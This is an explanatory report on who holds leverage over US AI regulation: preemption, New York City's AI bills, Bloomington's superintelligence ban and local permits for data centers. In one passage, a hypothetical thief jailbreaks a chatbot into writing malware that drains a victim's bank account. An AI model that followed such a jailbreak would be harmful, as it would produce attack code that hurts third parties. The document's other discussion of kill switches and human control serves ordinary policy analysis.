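# Who has leverage over AI regulation: companies, cities, states and national governments

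## What is leverage over AI regulation, and what powers does each side hold?

In the United States, city councils, state legislatures, Congress, the president and the courts each control part of the rules for artificial intelligence (AI), and the companies that build the most capable AI systems try to influence all of them. Leverage is the ability to make another party act against its preferences. For example, a state has leverage over an AI company if it can make the company publish safety procedures that it would rather keep private. If the company can get the legislature to drop that requirement, it has leverage over the state.

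Political scientists have used a similar idea since the 1950s. In *The Concept of Power*, Dahl wrote that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Leverage in this sense is hard to measure because nobody can observe what B would otherwise have done. If AI companies oppose a bill and the governor vetoes it, the companies had leverage over the governor only if the governor would have signed the bill without their opposition. A tally of who won is therefore weak evidence of leverage. The evidence is stronger when a party reverses a public position or accepts an outcome it had fought to avoid.

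### Four kinds of leverage

Legal authority is the right to give orders that courts will enforce. For example, a health inspector who finds rats in a restaurant kitchen can close the restaurant even if the owner objects. Governments hold nearly all legal authority, but a company can use a court's authority against a government by suing. If the company persuades a judge that a law is unconstitutional, the judge's order binds the government.

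Bargaining power comes from controlling something the other side needs. When a pipe bursts on a Sunday, the only plumber in town who works Sundays can charge a high price. Governments usually bargain with money. In the 1980s, Congress got the states to adopt a minimum drinking age of 21 by threatening to withhold part of their highway funds. The law firm Steptoe cites this precedent in a briefing on AI policy.

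A company has structural power when it influences a government without lobbying, because the government depends on its investment, products or expertise. In a town where one mill employs half the adults, the council may drop a plan to tax the mill without hearing from the owners. Whether this counts as power is an old dispute, and *Power and luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2012) discusses the suggestion that people who get what they want without trying are merely lucky. Under the definition of leverage above, the mill has leverage if the council would otherwise have passed the tax, but its owners were merely lucky if the council never wanted the tax. A similar dependence exists for AI. Technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the November 2026 midterm elections, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026), and a legislator who saw that might soften a bill before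 any lobbyist called.

Control of the agenda is the power to decide which questions come up. A parent who asks "pizza or pasta?" has already ruled out going to a restaurant. Dahl's study of New Haven, Connecticut, looked at who got their way when the city made decisions. Critics objected in the 1960s that this method misses any issue that influential people keep from reaching a decision.

The majority party's leaders largely decide which bills get a vote in the House of Representatives, so a bill can die there without anyone voting against it. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. One of them would have required developers of advanced AI to report incidents and submit to outside audits. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the leaders meant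 to block these bills or had other priorities before an election.

### The parties and their powers

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Laws often identify them by the computing power they use in training. They have money, products that governments want to buy, and more knowledge of their own models than any regulator has, but they cannot give a government orders.

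States have the broadest legal authority. Under what American lawyers call the police power, a state can regulate for public health, safety and welfare without pointing to any special permission in the US Constitution. Congress does need such permission, and for business regulation it usually relies on its power over trade between states. Each state also has an attorney general, who can take companies to court. The states are using these powers. Nearly every state with a legislative session in 2026 introduced AI bills, and Illinois passed a law that requires independent audits of certain large frontier developers, according to Jones (2026), in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*. (CCIA, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, is a trade group that wants one national approach, so it has a reason to stress how much the states are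 doing. And most bills that legislators introduce never become law.)

Cities and counties pass local ordinances, decide which AI tools their own police and offices may use, and control much of what developers can build on local land. They have less legal independence than states or national governments.

Congress can pass laws that bind the whole country, spend money with conditions attached, and investigate. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's alert to clients, predicts that the new Democratic majorities will use hearings, document requests and subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony) to examine the administration's AI policy and how companies test their models before release. Unlike a statute, a subpoena doesn't need the president's signature, so it is useful to a Congress that disagrees with the White House.

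The president directs the federal agencies, several of which have powers that matter to AI companies. The Commerce Department decides which advanced chips American firms may sell abroad. The Department of War, as the administration calls the Defense Department, buys AI systems. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces an older law against unfair and deceptive business practices, which applies to AI companies as well as other businesses.

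Courts can strike down what any of the others do, but only after somebody brings a case, and they are slow. Manatt's *The Coming AI Preemption War*, another law firm's briefing, forecasts that a Supreme Court answer on state AI laws will take several years, if one comes at all. In the meantime, a state law normally stays in force unless a judge suspends it.

### When federal and state law collide

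The Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land", and state judges must follow it even when their own state's law conflicts with it. Preemption is the displacement of a lower government's law by a higher government's law. Adkins, Pepper and Sykes (2023) sort it into two types in *Federal Preemption*, a primer for members of Congress. Express preemption occurs when a federal statute or regulation contains words that displace state law. Implied preemption occurs when a court infers from the structure and purpose of a federal law that Congress meant to displace state law but did not say so.

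Implied preemption takes two forms. In field preemption, federal rules cover a subject so thoroughly, or the federal interest in it is so dominant, that states cannot add rules of their own. The Supreme Court has found field preemption in nuclear safety, the registration of foreigners and locomotive equipment. Conflict preemption applies when a company cannot obey both state and federal law, or when the state law obstructs a federal goal. The Court has found it impossible to obey both laws even when the company could have avoided the conflict by taking its product off the market.

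Congress can also choose whether a federal law sets a floor, which lets states keep stricter rules, or a ceiling, which forbids them. The federal statute on electronic fund transfers is a floor because it preserves state laws that protect consumers better than it does. Federal meat inspection law works as a ceiling because it bars state requirements "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones. In 2012 the Supreme Court relied on those words to strike down California's extra rules for slaughterhouses, even though the slaughterhouses could have followed both sets of rules.

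The same choice would matter a great deal for AI. California's law on frontier developers, known as SB 53, sets deadlines as short as 24 hours for reporting certain critical incidents, according to Manatt. If Congress passed a law that gave developers 72 hours, California could keep its 24-hour deadline only if the federal law were a floor. A federal ceiling would eliminate that deadline and so loosen the rules for every company California covers, even though it would look like new regulation.

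Many federal statutes include a savings clause, which lists the lower-level laws the statute leaves in force. These clauses protect less than they seem to. The federal car safety statute, for example, has one that preserves ordinary lawsuits against manufacturers. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court relied on that clause to hold that the statute did not expressly preempt a driver's lawsuit, but still found the lawsuit impliedly preempted by federal law. Someone who reads only the savings clause of a draft AI bill can therefore badly misjudge which laws the bill would override.

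Courts sometimes presume that Congress did not mean to displace the states' traditional powers unless that was its "clear and manifest purpose". Adkins and colleagues recount that the Supreme Court has called this presumption a cornerstone in some cases and ignored it in others, and that a 2016 decision suggested it does not apply at all when a federal statute expressly preempts state law. The underlying debate over preemption is much older than AI. Supporters want uniform rules for national businesses, written by expert federal agencies, while opponents want states to be able to experiment and to answer to their own voters.

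### Why an executive order cannot repeal a state law

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy. The order did not cancel those laws, though some press coverage treated it as if it had. As Steptoe explains, an executive order is an instruction to the executive branch, and preemption requires federal law. Steptoe adds that only Congress can preempt state law, but a federal agency's regulation can also do so if Congress has given the agency authority to issue it. A president who wants to displace state law therefore still needs a statute that authorizes it.

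The order therefore relies on pressure. It tells the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court and tells agencies to withhold some federal grants from states with "restrictive" AI laws. The law limits such grant conditions. In 2012 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not make states expand Medicaid, a health program, by threatening to take away their existing Medicaid money, because so large a threat left them no real choice. Six months after the order, states were regulating AI more than before, according to the Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations. Some are forging ahead* (2026).

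### The missing federal statute

As of December 2026, the United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute. Congress failed to pass one in 2025. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes a June 2026 draft bill that would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that in September Congress still had no consensus and Trump still opposed regulation. On 1 December the CCIA was still asking for a consistent national approach.

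Rijo (2026) argues in *Democrats win Congress* that the November elections upended Republican plans to preempt state AI laws. Smith expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks a federal standard has become possible. WilmerHale counted 256 Democratic seats in the House and 55 in the Senate, with a few races still open. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of each chamber, which means 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Democrats can investigate AI companies on their own, but to legislate they need some Republican votes and Trump's consent, or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

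Without a federal statute, no text expressly preempts state AI laws as a whole, so their opponents have to argue from implied preemption or directly from the Constitution. Those arguments are harder to win.

### Why cities depend on their states

The US Constitution divides power between the federal government and the states and does not mention cities, which get their powers from their states. In states with home rule, the state constitution or statutes let cities pass their own laws on local matters. Other states follow the stricter Dillon's rule, named after John Dillon, a nineteenth-century Iowa judge. Under Dillon's rule, a city has only the powers the state expressly grants, those necessarily implied by that grant, and those the city cannot function without. If there is real doubt about whether a city has a power, courts rule that it does not. Many states mix the two approaches.

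Suppose a council wants to require every business in town to put a notice on its customer-service chatbots. With home rule, the council can usually pass the ordinance and defend it in court. Under Dillon's rule, its lawyers must first find a state statute that allows it. The state legislature can override most local ordinances even under home rule, although some state constitutions protect purely local affairs.

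A city's dependence on its state sometimes helps it resist federal preemption. In 1991 the Supreme Court held that local pesticide ordinances survived a federal pesticide law, even though the law's savings clause mentioned only the "State". The Court reasoned partly that local governments are "convenient agencies" through which a state exercises its own power. It applied the same reasoning to city rules for tow trucks in 2002. So if Congress preserved certain "State" laws on AI, city ordinances on the same subject would probably survive too, unless Congress clearly provided otherwise.

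### The limit on rules that reach across state lines

State and local laws face another constitutional limit. The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between states, and courts infer from this that states may not discriminate against or unduly burden that trade. This rule is called the dormant Commerce Clause because it applies even when Congress has not used that power. Courts nearly always strike down laws that favor local businesses over outsiders. For laws that treat everyone alike, they use a more lenient test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), striking down a law only if its burden on interstate trade is clearly excessive compared with its local benefit.

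State AI laws look vulnerable to this argument because no company can train or sell a model inside one state only. Manatt expects the Justice Department to argue this. States would answer that their laws protect consumers and public safety and that any effect elsewhere is incidental. How courts balance these interests depends heavily on the facts of each case, and they often defer to a state with a plausible safety purpose. In 2023 the Supreme Court let stand a California law against selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the pork sold in California came from farms in other states. That ruling is encouraging for states with AI laws, but nobody knows yet how a court would weigh the cost of changing a frontier model.

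### Developers, users and sites

AI regulation covers developers, users and physical sites, and a government with strong powers over one may have weak powers over another. Rules on developers, such as the Illinois audits and California's incident reports, govern how a company trains, tests and releases a model. Rules on users govern what an employer, a hospital or a police department does with a model that somebody else built. Rules on physical sites govern where a company may build the data centers that run models, how much power and water they may draw, and who pays for the new power lines.

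A county can block a data center by refusing a building permit, but it would struggle to make the company change how it tests a model in another state. The federal government controls chip exports but generally leaves the zoning of private land to states and localities. Rules on users suit small governments best because the users are nearby. For example, a city doesn't need a company's cooperation to forbid its own police to use that company's face-recognition system.

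The distinction also determines how much state and local power a preemption law would remove. A bill that displaced only state laws on AI development, as the June draft proposed, could end the Illinois audits but leave in place a state's rules for employers and a county's decisions about land. A company freed from state rules on models could still need a county board's permit for a data center. Data centers had meanwhile become an election issue, and WilmerHale's *Data Centers and the 2026 Midterms* (2026) lists grid costs and regulation among the trends.

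## What can a city require of AI companies?

Since 2023, New York City has regulated AI software that employers use to choose among job applicants, and its experience is the best evidence so far of what a city can enforce. The city council passed the law, Local Law 144, in 2021. It was the first of its kind in the United States, according to *Artificially Inevitable* (2026), a report by the New York City Public Advocate, the city's elected watchdog.

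### How New York regulates hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to employers and employment agencies that use automated hiring software, and puts no duties on the companies that make it. If a hotel chain uses a program to read résumés and pick applicants to interview, an independent auditor must have tested the program for bias within the past year, and the chain must publish a summary of the results. The chain must also tell applicants who live in the city about the program at least ten business days before using it on them.

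The audit consists mostly of calculating impact ratios. For each race and sex category, the auditor divides the selection rate, which is the share of applicants the program picks, by that of the group with the highest rate. If the program picks 40 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer with a ratio of 0.3 can publish it and keep using the program, although a rejected applicant might use the figure as evidence in a discrimination suit.

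Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of using an unaudited tool counts as a separate violation. An employer that used one for 30 days could owe up to $44,000. Each failure to notify an applicant is also a separate violation, so an employer with thousands of applicants could in theory owe millions.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mostly by responding to complaints. Employers don't have to send the department their audits or tell it that they use a hiring tool. The department also wrote rules in 2023 that narrowed the law. Under those rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by other means. If the hotel chain gives the program's recommendation the same weight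 as a manager's opinion, it needs no audit.

### Two complaints in two years

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of the department's enforcement in December 2025. State auditors found at least 17 problems among the same 32 companies where city staff had found one.

The department had received only two complaints about hiring tools in two years. Part of the reason may be the city's telephone help line, where operators misrouted the auditors' test calls. But even a perfect help line would miss most violations. Applicants usually learn that software has screened them only if the employer gives them the required notice, so when an employer illegally skips the notice, the people most likely to complain usually don't know they have a reason to.

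Academic researchers found similarly little visible compliance. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13, less than 5% in each case. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, since some may not use such tools and others may have decided that theirs fall outside the definition. The researchers called the result "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell these employers from ones that are violating the law. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners and concluded that unclear definitions and practical obstacles had kept the law from creating an effective audit system.

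New York had enough legal power over these employers, since they have offices and staff in the city and it can fine them. The law was weak because the council chose to regulate through disclosure, the department chose a narrow definition, and nobody went looking for violations. It probably made some of the 18 employers publish audits they would otherwise have kept private or never commissioned. The city therefore had some leverage, but only over a few users of AI rather than its developers.

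### The bills of September 2026

On 25 September 2026 the council's speaker, Julie Menin, unveiled a package of ten AI bills that would go much further (Introductions 161, 504 and 2599 to 2606). According to *New York City writes bill to rein in AI* (Gioino, 2026), Menin sees them as a case of cities acting when the federal government does not.

*NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) reports that Introduction 2602, the lead bill, would require an independent third party to validate an AI system before any business could market, sell or deploy it in the city. This is a much stronger requirement than the one for hiring tools. An employer can keep using a hiring tool after publishing a bad bias audit, but a company could not sell or deploy a system in New York if it failed validation. A similar arrangement exists for electrical appliances, which private laboratories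 test for safety before shops sell them. Those laboratories work from detailed published standards, and there is no comparable standard for a general-purpose AI model.

The lead bill would also require a "kill switch" that a human operates. How hard this is to comply with depends on who must have the switch. A shop can easily turn off the chatbot on its website, but the model behind it would keep serving other customers. The developer can shut down a model that runs only on its own servers, but nobody can shut down every copy of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Requiring a switch that worked on all copies would therefore in effect ban open-weight models. A rule that covered only each business's own system would be easy to meet but would do little about a dangerous model.

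Another bill would pay whistleblowers a share of the fines that the city recovers from AI companies. WNYC's *The NYC Council is tackling AI* describes this as a pilot and the first such incentive program in the nation. New York already lets residents who film a truck breaking its idling rules collect a quarter of the fine, and they file tens of thousands of complaints a year. By comparison, hiring tools drew two complaints in two years, which suggests rewards could help the city find violations it now misses.

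But anyone on the street can see an idling truck, while only insiders can see an AI company's testing, and an employee who reports it may be giving up a career. The reward would have to be large to persuade employees to report, and a quarter of the hiring law's maximum fine of $1,500 per violation is only $375.

The package would also let New Yorkers sue AI companies whose weak safeguards lead to harm from jailbreaking, or tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules. If a thief jailbroke a chatbot, got it to write malicious software and emptied a Queens resident's bank account, the victim could sue the company without waiting for a city inspector to act. Winning would be harder, because she would have to connect the theft to that particular chatbot, and the thief's conversations with it are on the company's servers. A lawsuit would at least let her demand those records, which she could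 not do by filing a complaint with the city.

The remaining proposals are narrower and include incident reports, rules for chatbots and disclosure, and measures against deceptive deepfakes. City agencies would have to report how AI affects their workforce.

### The hearing of 5 October

The New York City Council considered the bills on 5 October at a hearing for all 51 members, its first such hearing since 2022. It invited the chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Four of the companies sent other staff instead. Anthropic sent Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, and the other three sent policy officials. The council had announced that all four would testify under oath.

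SpaceXAI was the exception. The council subpoenaed it, and on the morning of the hearing Chen reported that it had responded but would probably not send anyone. A city council has limited means of enforcing a subpoena. It would normally have to ask a state court to do so, and New York subpoenas generally don't reach people outside the state.

Former employees Jacob Coxon of Anthropic, whose resignation in September had drawn wide attention, Alex Turner of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of OpenAI were also due to speak. ABC News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) reported that people who had recently left the companies described a reckless culture. The companies' representatives replied that they were focused on safety and that their products already improve people's lives.

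The representatives were open to some of the council's suggestions, but this is weak evidence that the city has leverage, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already said publicly that advanced AI needs regulation. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI went a little further and testified under oath that companies should not train models unless they can make "an extremely strong case" for keeping them under human control. However, this leaves OpenAI to judge whether its own case is strong enough.

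Menin asked each company to put a number on the risk of catastrophe. Dwyer would not, saying it didn't matter whether the chance was 1% or 20% because neither was acceptable. Menin called the response "flippant at best". Requiring validation before sale is more likely to cause conflict. Gioino notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told senators in 2025 that requiring government approval to release AI would be a disaster. The city's bill relies on a third party rather than a government office, but a company that failed validation would still be unable to sell.

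### Would the bills work?

The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, makes the most detailed case against the package. In written testimony for the Chamber, Tomkowitz (2026) objects that New York State has just enacted the RAISE Act, its own law on frontier developers, and asks the council to consider whether city bills are still necessary. The state law overlaps with the package on incident reporting by the largest developers, but much less on the rest, because it doesn't cover a restaurant's chatbot or a small company that sells software to landlords.

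Overlap also creates a legal risk. New York's constitution gives its cities home rule, but a city law can't conflict with state law, and courts also strike down local rules on subjects that the state meant to regulate alone. Tomkowitz treats the overlap as a question of good policy and doesn't argue that the RAISE Act blocks the city's bills. A company facing a fine would have good reason to argue that in court.

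California's SB 53 overrides any city or county rule adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, therefore has less legal power over their safety practices than New York may have.

Tomkowitz is more persuasive about undefined standards. Several of the bills would require companies to meet standards that are undefined or that officials would write later, so a company cannot yet know what it would have to do or what that would cost. New York had the same problem with its hiring law. The law took effect in January 2023, but the city put off enforcement until July while it finished the rules. The council could write a similar delay into the new bills. Deciding what a validator should test would be harder, since even specialists disagree about how to show that a general-purpose model is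 safe.

AlleyWatch's *Should AI Be Regulated City by City?* (2026), a commentary on a New York startup news site, argues that a city-run permit system for every AI tool would burden startups most. The effect would depend on the price. If validating a tool cost $50,000, OpenAI could easily afford it, but a company with five employees might stay out of New York or drop the product. The city could then end up with fewer AI companies, and the large ones with less competition.

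Broad definitions make this worse. Tomkowitz warns that terms such as "AI model" and "chatbot" could cover routine office software and customer-service tools. The Chamber proposes limiting the duties to high-risk uses, which would spare most small firms. It also proposes replacing mandatory approval with risk assessments and documentation, but that would remove the city's power to keep an unvalidated product off the market, which is the main thing the bill adds to existing law. Exempting low-risk tools would answer the complaint about startups without giving up that power.

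The Chamber also opposes the right to sue and the whistleblower awards, which Tomkowitz says may encourage speculative lawsuits. It supports emergency planning and protection for workers who report safety concerns in good faith. The hiring law's record is a reason for the council to keep some form of award or right to sue, because a city that relies on its own inspectors and unpaid complaints may find few violations.

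In response to the objections, Menin argues that regulation helps the industry by giving people faith in its products. She told Gioino that the city regulates "everything from barber shops to nail salons" but has very few rules for AI. The comparison works for businesses that use AI in the city. An inspector can visit a nail salon, and the authorities can close it. But a model running in a data center in another state has no premises in New York to inspect, so the city would have to act against the company's local office, customers or sales.

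New York is better placed than most cities to set requirements for AI companies. The Public Advocate's report notes that Google, Amazon and OpenAI have been opening offices there, and leaving a market of more than eight million people would be expensive. If companies changed a product everywhere to satisfy New York, the city's rule would become a de facto standard that they follow even where no law requires it. But the report also credits the technology sector with much of the city's growth since the pandemic, so council members have a reason not to drive it away.

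The Electronic Privacy Information Center, or EPIC (2026), urged the council at the October hearing to address the harms that AI is already causing New Yorkers. The package covers deepfakes and chatbots as well as future catastrophes. But the hiring law also deals with a current harm, and the city could enforce it properly without new legislation.

The council had apparently not voted on the AI package by early December 2026, but in November it passed a technology bill over business opposition. The bill bans surveillance pricing, the practice of using people's personal data to decide what to charge them. Tissera (2026), in *Julie Menin’s surveillance pricing ban passes the council*, reported that Menin sponsored the ban and rejected arguments against it from companies such as Uber. Like the hiring law, the ban governs how businesses treat people in the city. It doesn't require anyone to redesign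 or test a frontier model.

### Bloomington's ban on superintelligence

Bloomington, Indiana, a university town of about 80,000 people, has called for a moratorium on developing general AI, which does not yet exist. Dave Rollo, a member of its council, proposed a resolution in 2023 that would have called for a moratorium until someone could guarantee the technology's "alignment with human values and well-being". He dropped it after Indiana University weighed in, according to the B Square Bulletin's *Bloomington resolution on hazards of general AI withdrawn*. Rollo tried again in 2026, and the City of Bloomington's *On the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a resolution with much the same demand, passed 9–0 on 10 June.

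A resolution of this kind only states an opinion, but the ordinance that the council passed on 4 November was meant to be legally binding. It would prohibit distributing or deploying artificial superintelligence within city limits. *Mocked city council 'superintelligence' ban aims to spur action elsewhere* (Sandweiss, 2026) explains that the term covers technology that can improve itself autonomously and can "vastly outperform[] any human" in measures of intelligence. The city could impose civil penalties or refer a violation to the county prosecutor, according to WBIW's *Bloomington Common Council passes ordinance banning Artificial Superintelligence* (2026).

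All seven members present voted for the ordinance, after amendments narrowed it, partly to protect ordinary users of AI. On 19 November Mayor Kerry Thomson announced she would not sign it. In Indiana an ordinance is vetoed if the mayor does nothing for ten days, whereas in New York City a bill becomes law if the mayor does nothing for 30. The council could override the veto with six of its nine votes, one fewer than the ordinance had already received. *Bloomington mayor vetoes AI superintelligence ban, citing research, enforcement and surveillance concerns* (Askins, 2026) gave 2 December as the first opportunity to do so, and there was no report of an override as of 5 December.

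Thomson gave two kinds of reasons. One was economic, as the city wants to attract AI researchers and entrepreneurs and she feared that the ban would discourage them. Rollo had answered this the day before, when he told the council that superintelligence was "emphatically not" what local technology firms or the university were using and praised their approach. He was right under the ordinance's definition, since nobody in Bloomington had such a system. An investor might still worry about how a future council or prosecutor would read that definition.

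Her other reasons, which concerned enforcement, are harder to answer. WBIW's *Mayor Kerry Thomson declines to sign Artificial Superintelligence Ordinance 2026-29* (2026) reprints her statement, in which she asks how the city would identify violations and what authority it has to regulate them. Suppose a company ran a superintelligent system in Virginia and a student used it from a dormitory in Bloomington. To detect that use, the city might have to monitor what people do on their own computers. Thomson called that possibility "especially troubling" because the city had recently strengthened its protections against government surveillance.

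Even a proven violation would cost a frontier developer almost nothing, because Indiana generally caps city fines at $2,500 for a first violation of an ordinance and $7,500 for later ones. The company could pay the fine, or block users in Bloomington and lose very little business. Neither would slow the system's development, which the ban on distribution and deployment doesn't cover.

The state could also cancel the ordinance. In 2021, Bloomington, Indiana, banned the retail sale of dogs and cats. The state legislature then passed a law requiring cities to allow shops to sell dogs from certain breeders and brokers. Parts of the ban became void on 1 July 2024, and the Bloomington Common Council (2024) had to rewrite the city code to match. If Indiana would do that for pet shops, it could easily do the same for an AI company considering building in the state.

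WBIW reported that local leaders hoped the ban would prompt other cities and higher levels of government to set similar safety standards. An unenforceable ordinance can do that if it gets attention, and this one did, though some of the attention was mocking. Thomson replied that a law has to do more than state a principle. The council had already stated the principle unanimously in June, without creating an enforcement problem. The ordinance would add publicity and a penalty that the city had little chance of collecting. After the veto, Rollo said he hoped to work with the mayor on a version she could sign.

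### Cities as customers

A city has fewer legal problems when it buys or uses the AI itself. It can find out what its own staff use without monitoring anyone's private computer, and it can write its demands into contracts, which companies can turn down if they object. One of the New York bills, for example, would require city contractors to report AI safety incidents within 24 hours.

Courts also give governments more freedom as customers than as regulators. In 1983 the Supreme Court let Boston require builders on city-funded projects to draw at least half their workers from the city. The dormant Commerce Clause would normally forbid this preference for locals, but the Court held that it does not apply when a city is spending its own money.

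This freedom has limits. In 2000 the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that restricted state agencies from buying from companies that did business in Burma, because it interfered with federal sanctions. A city should therefore tie its demands on AI companies to what it is buying. New York could safely insist on incident reports about software its own agencies use. If it refused to buy anything from a company because of models the company sells to others, it would be using its budget to regulate, and a federal law on AI development might preempt the policy.

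A more practical limit is how much a city spends on AI. New York spends tens of billions of dollars a year on goods and services, but only a small part of it on AI, and most cities are minor customers for a company like Google. Some have responded by joining together. In 2023 San José, California, convened the GovAI Coalition, a group of public agencies that share standard contract terms for AI and a fact sheet that sellers fill in about how their systems work. Sellers can ignore a request for this information more easily when it comes from one small city than when it comes from hundreds of agencies.

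Cities don't always use the control they have. In 2024 the news site The Markup found that New York City's chatbot for business owners, built on Microsoft's AI software, was giving illegal advice, such as telling employers they could take a share of their workers' tips. The city could have switched it off immediately, without a new law or a lawsuit, but it added warnings and left the chatbot running.

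Bloomington's city council banned automated license plate readers, including Flock's, in October 2026, according to the Indiana Daily Student's *Bloomington City Council bans Flock, all automated license plate reader technology* (2026). This ban is easier to enforce than the superintelligence ordinance because the cameras stand on local streets, where officials can find and remove them.

School districts have similar control over classrooms. Education Week reported in September 2026, in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?*, that the two largest districts in the country had announced bans on student use of generative AI. New York's applies to elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students. (The Los Angeles district has its own elected board and doesn't answer to the city council.)

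A school district could gain bargaining power by banning a chatbot. AI companies want students to grow up using their products, so the district could offer to lift the ban in return for a concession, such as a promise not to train models on children's work. But the company has to believe that the ban will last. New York City's schools blocked ChatGPT on their devices and networks in January 2023 and reversed the decision four months later, when the chancellor called the first response knee-jerk. A district's ban also doesn't stop students from using the chatbot on their phones at home.

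## Does local control over data centers give communities power over AI companies?

A company usually needs a local permit before it can build a data center, so the council can stop a project by doing nothing. The local government also doesn't need inspectors to find data centers, because they are the size of several football fields. New York City's hiring law was harder to enforce because the city had to look for employers that were breaking it, which it mostly didn't do.

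### Why a town can bargain

AI companies train and run their models on many thousands of chips, which need a building, a lot of electricity and often water for cooling. A company can choose among many towns before it builds but can't move the building afterwards, so it wants permits, power and tax terms settled before it spends most of the money.

Delay is also expensive. If a company has bought $10 billion of chips that it expects to use for five years, opening the building a year late wastes about $2 billion of their value. The company could install the chips elsewhere, but space is scarce. Only 1.4% of data-center capacity in the main North American markets was vacant in the first half of 2026, according to Data Center Frontier's *CBRE*, which covers figures from the property firm CBRE.

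A town has the most bargaining power just before it approves a data center. Once a company has its permits and has started building, state law generally protects its right to finish under the existing rules. A town that forgot to ask for a noise limit may not be able to get one until the company wants to expand.

### What a town can refuse, and who can overrule it

A zoning code divides a town into districts and lists what owners may build in each. If the code allows data centers in an industrial district, officials must normally approve any plan there that meets the written standards. If the site is farmland, the company needs the council to rezone it, and the council has wide discretion to refuse. In Wake County, North Carolina, the developers of a 250-megawatt project withdrew their requests for annexation and rezoning after protests and local zoning changes (Fortune, June 2026).

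Courts can overturn a town's arbitrary refusal to allow a data center, and in some states they can overturn zoning that excludes a lawful business entirely. State legislatures can also let a state agency approve projects over local objections. Michigan did this in 2023 for large wind and solar farms, and a state could do the same for data centers.

Some zoning codes allow a data center only with a special-use permit, which a local board grants after a public hearing. The board can attach conditions, such as a wall to block noise or a cap on water use. It needs evidence to refuse a permit, and its conditions generally have to concern the effects of using the land. The Supreme Court has also held that when a government demands land or money in return for a permit, the demand must be connected to the harm the project would do and roughly proportional to it.

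A moratorium pauses new projects while officials write rules. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) lists several that local governments adopted before anyone had proposed a project. Harpersville, Alabama, paused data centers for six months after developers approached neighboring communities. Independence County, Arkansas, cited its limited water supply and adopted a moratorium through 2031. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month building moratorium at Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle landowners to compensation. Longer moratoriums are easier to challenge in court, and states can limit how long a local one lasts.

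A tax abatement lowers a company's property taxes for a number of years. Companies have no right to one, so a council can refuse or ask for something in return. However, the largest tax break is often the state's sales-tax exemption for equipment, and the town doesn't control that exemption. Egan, writing for the market research firm Industrial Info Resources, quotes a report that rolling back tax breaks contributed to the suspension of major projects in Minnesota and South Dakota.

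In a community benefit agreement, the company promises things such as a fire engine or a park in return for local support. Because this is a contract, its terms can go well beyond what a permit could require and a court can enforce them, but the town can't make the company sign.

Local control over electricity is weaker. A city that owns its water or power utility can set terms for connecting a data center, but most Americans buy electricity from private utilities. State utility commissions approve those utilities' rates, and a town can only argue its case before them. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate power lines and gas pipelines. A company that generates its own power avoids some of this regulation, although gas turbines need an air permit, usually from the state.

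The federal government can also offer its own land, where local zoning generally doesn't bind it. In 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its sites for AI data centers, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee. Elsewhere, towns keep most of their authority for now. Even President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws made an exception for data-center infrastructure.

### How many projects have communities stopped?

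Several organizations count the projects that local opposition has affected, and their totals differ because they count different things. Data Center Watch, which belongs to the AI intelligence company 10a Labs, counts delayed projects as well as blocked ones. It found 48 blocked or stalled projects in 2025 (Fortune, May 2026). Its *Q1 2026* reports more than that for the first three months of 2026, and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives Data Center Watch's figures for the second quarter.

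Heatmap's *Local Opposition to Data Centers Explodes in 2026* (2026) counts only cancellations that followed local pushback, using press accounts, public records and project announcements. In the most recent count, Relae, a climate company formerly called Carbon Direct, found that community opposition stopped 16 projects in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier (Johnson, *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*, 2026).

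| Compiler | Period | What it counts | Projects | Announced value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch, in Fortune | All of 2025 | Blocked or delayed | 48 | $156 billion |
| Data Center Watch | January–March 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion |
| Heatmap | January–March 2026 | Cancelled | 20 | $41.7 billion |
| Data Center Watch, in TechSpot | April–June 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
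| Relae, in Johnson | July–September 2026 | Stopped | 16 | $64 billion |

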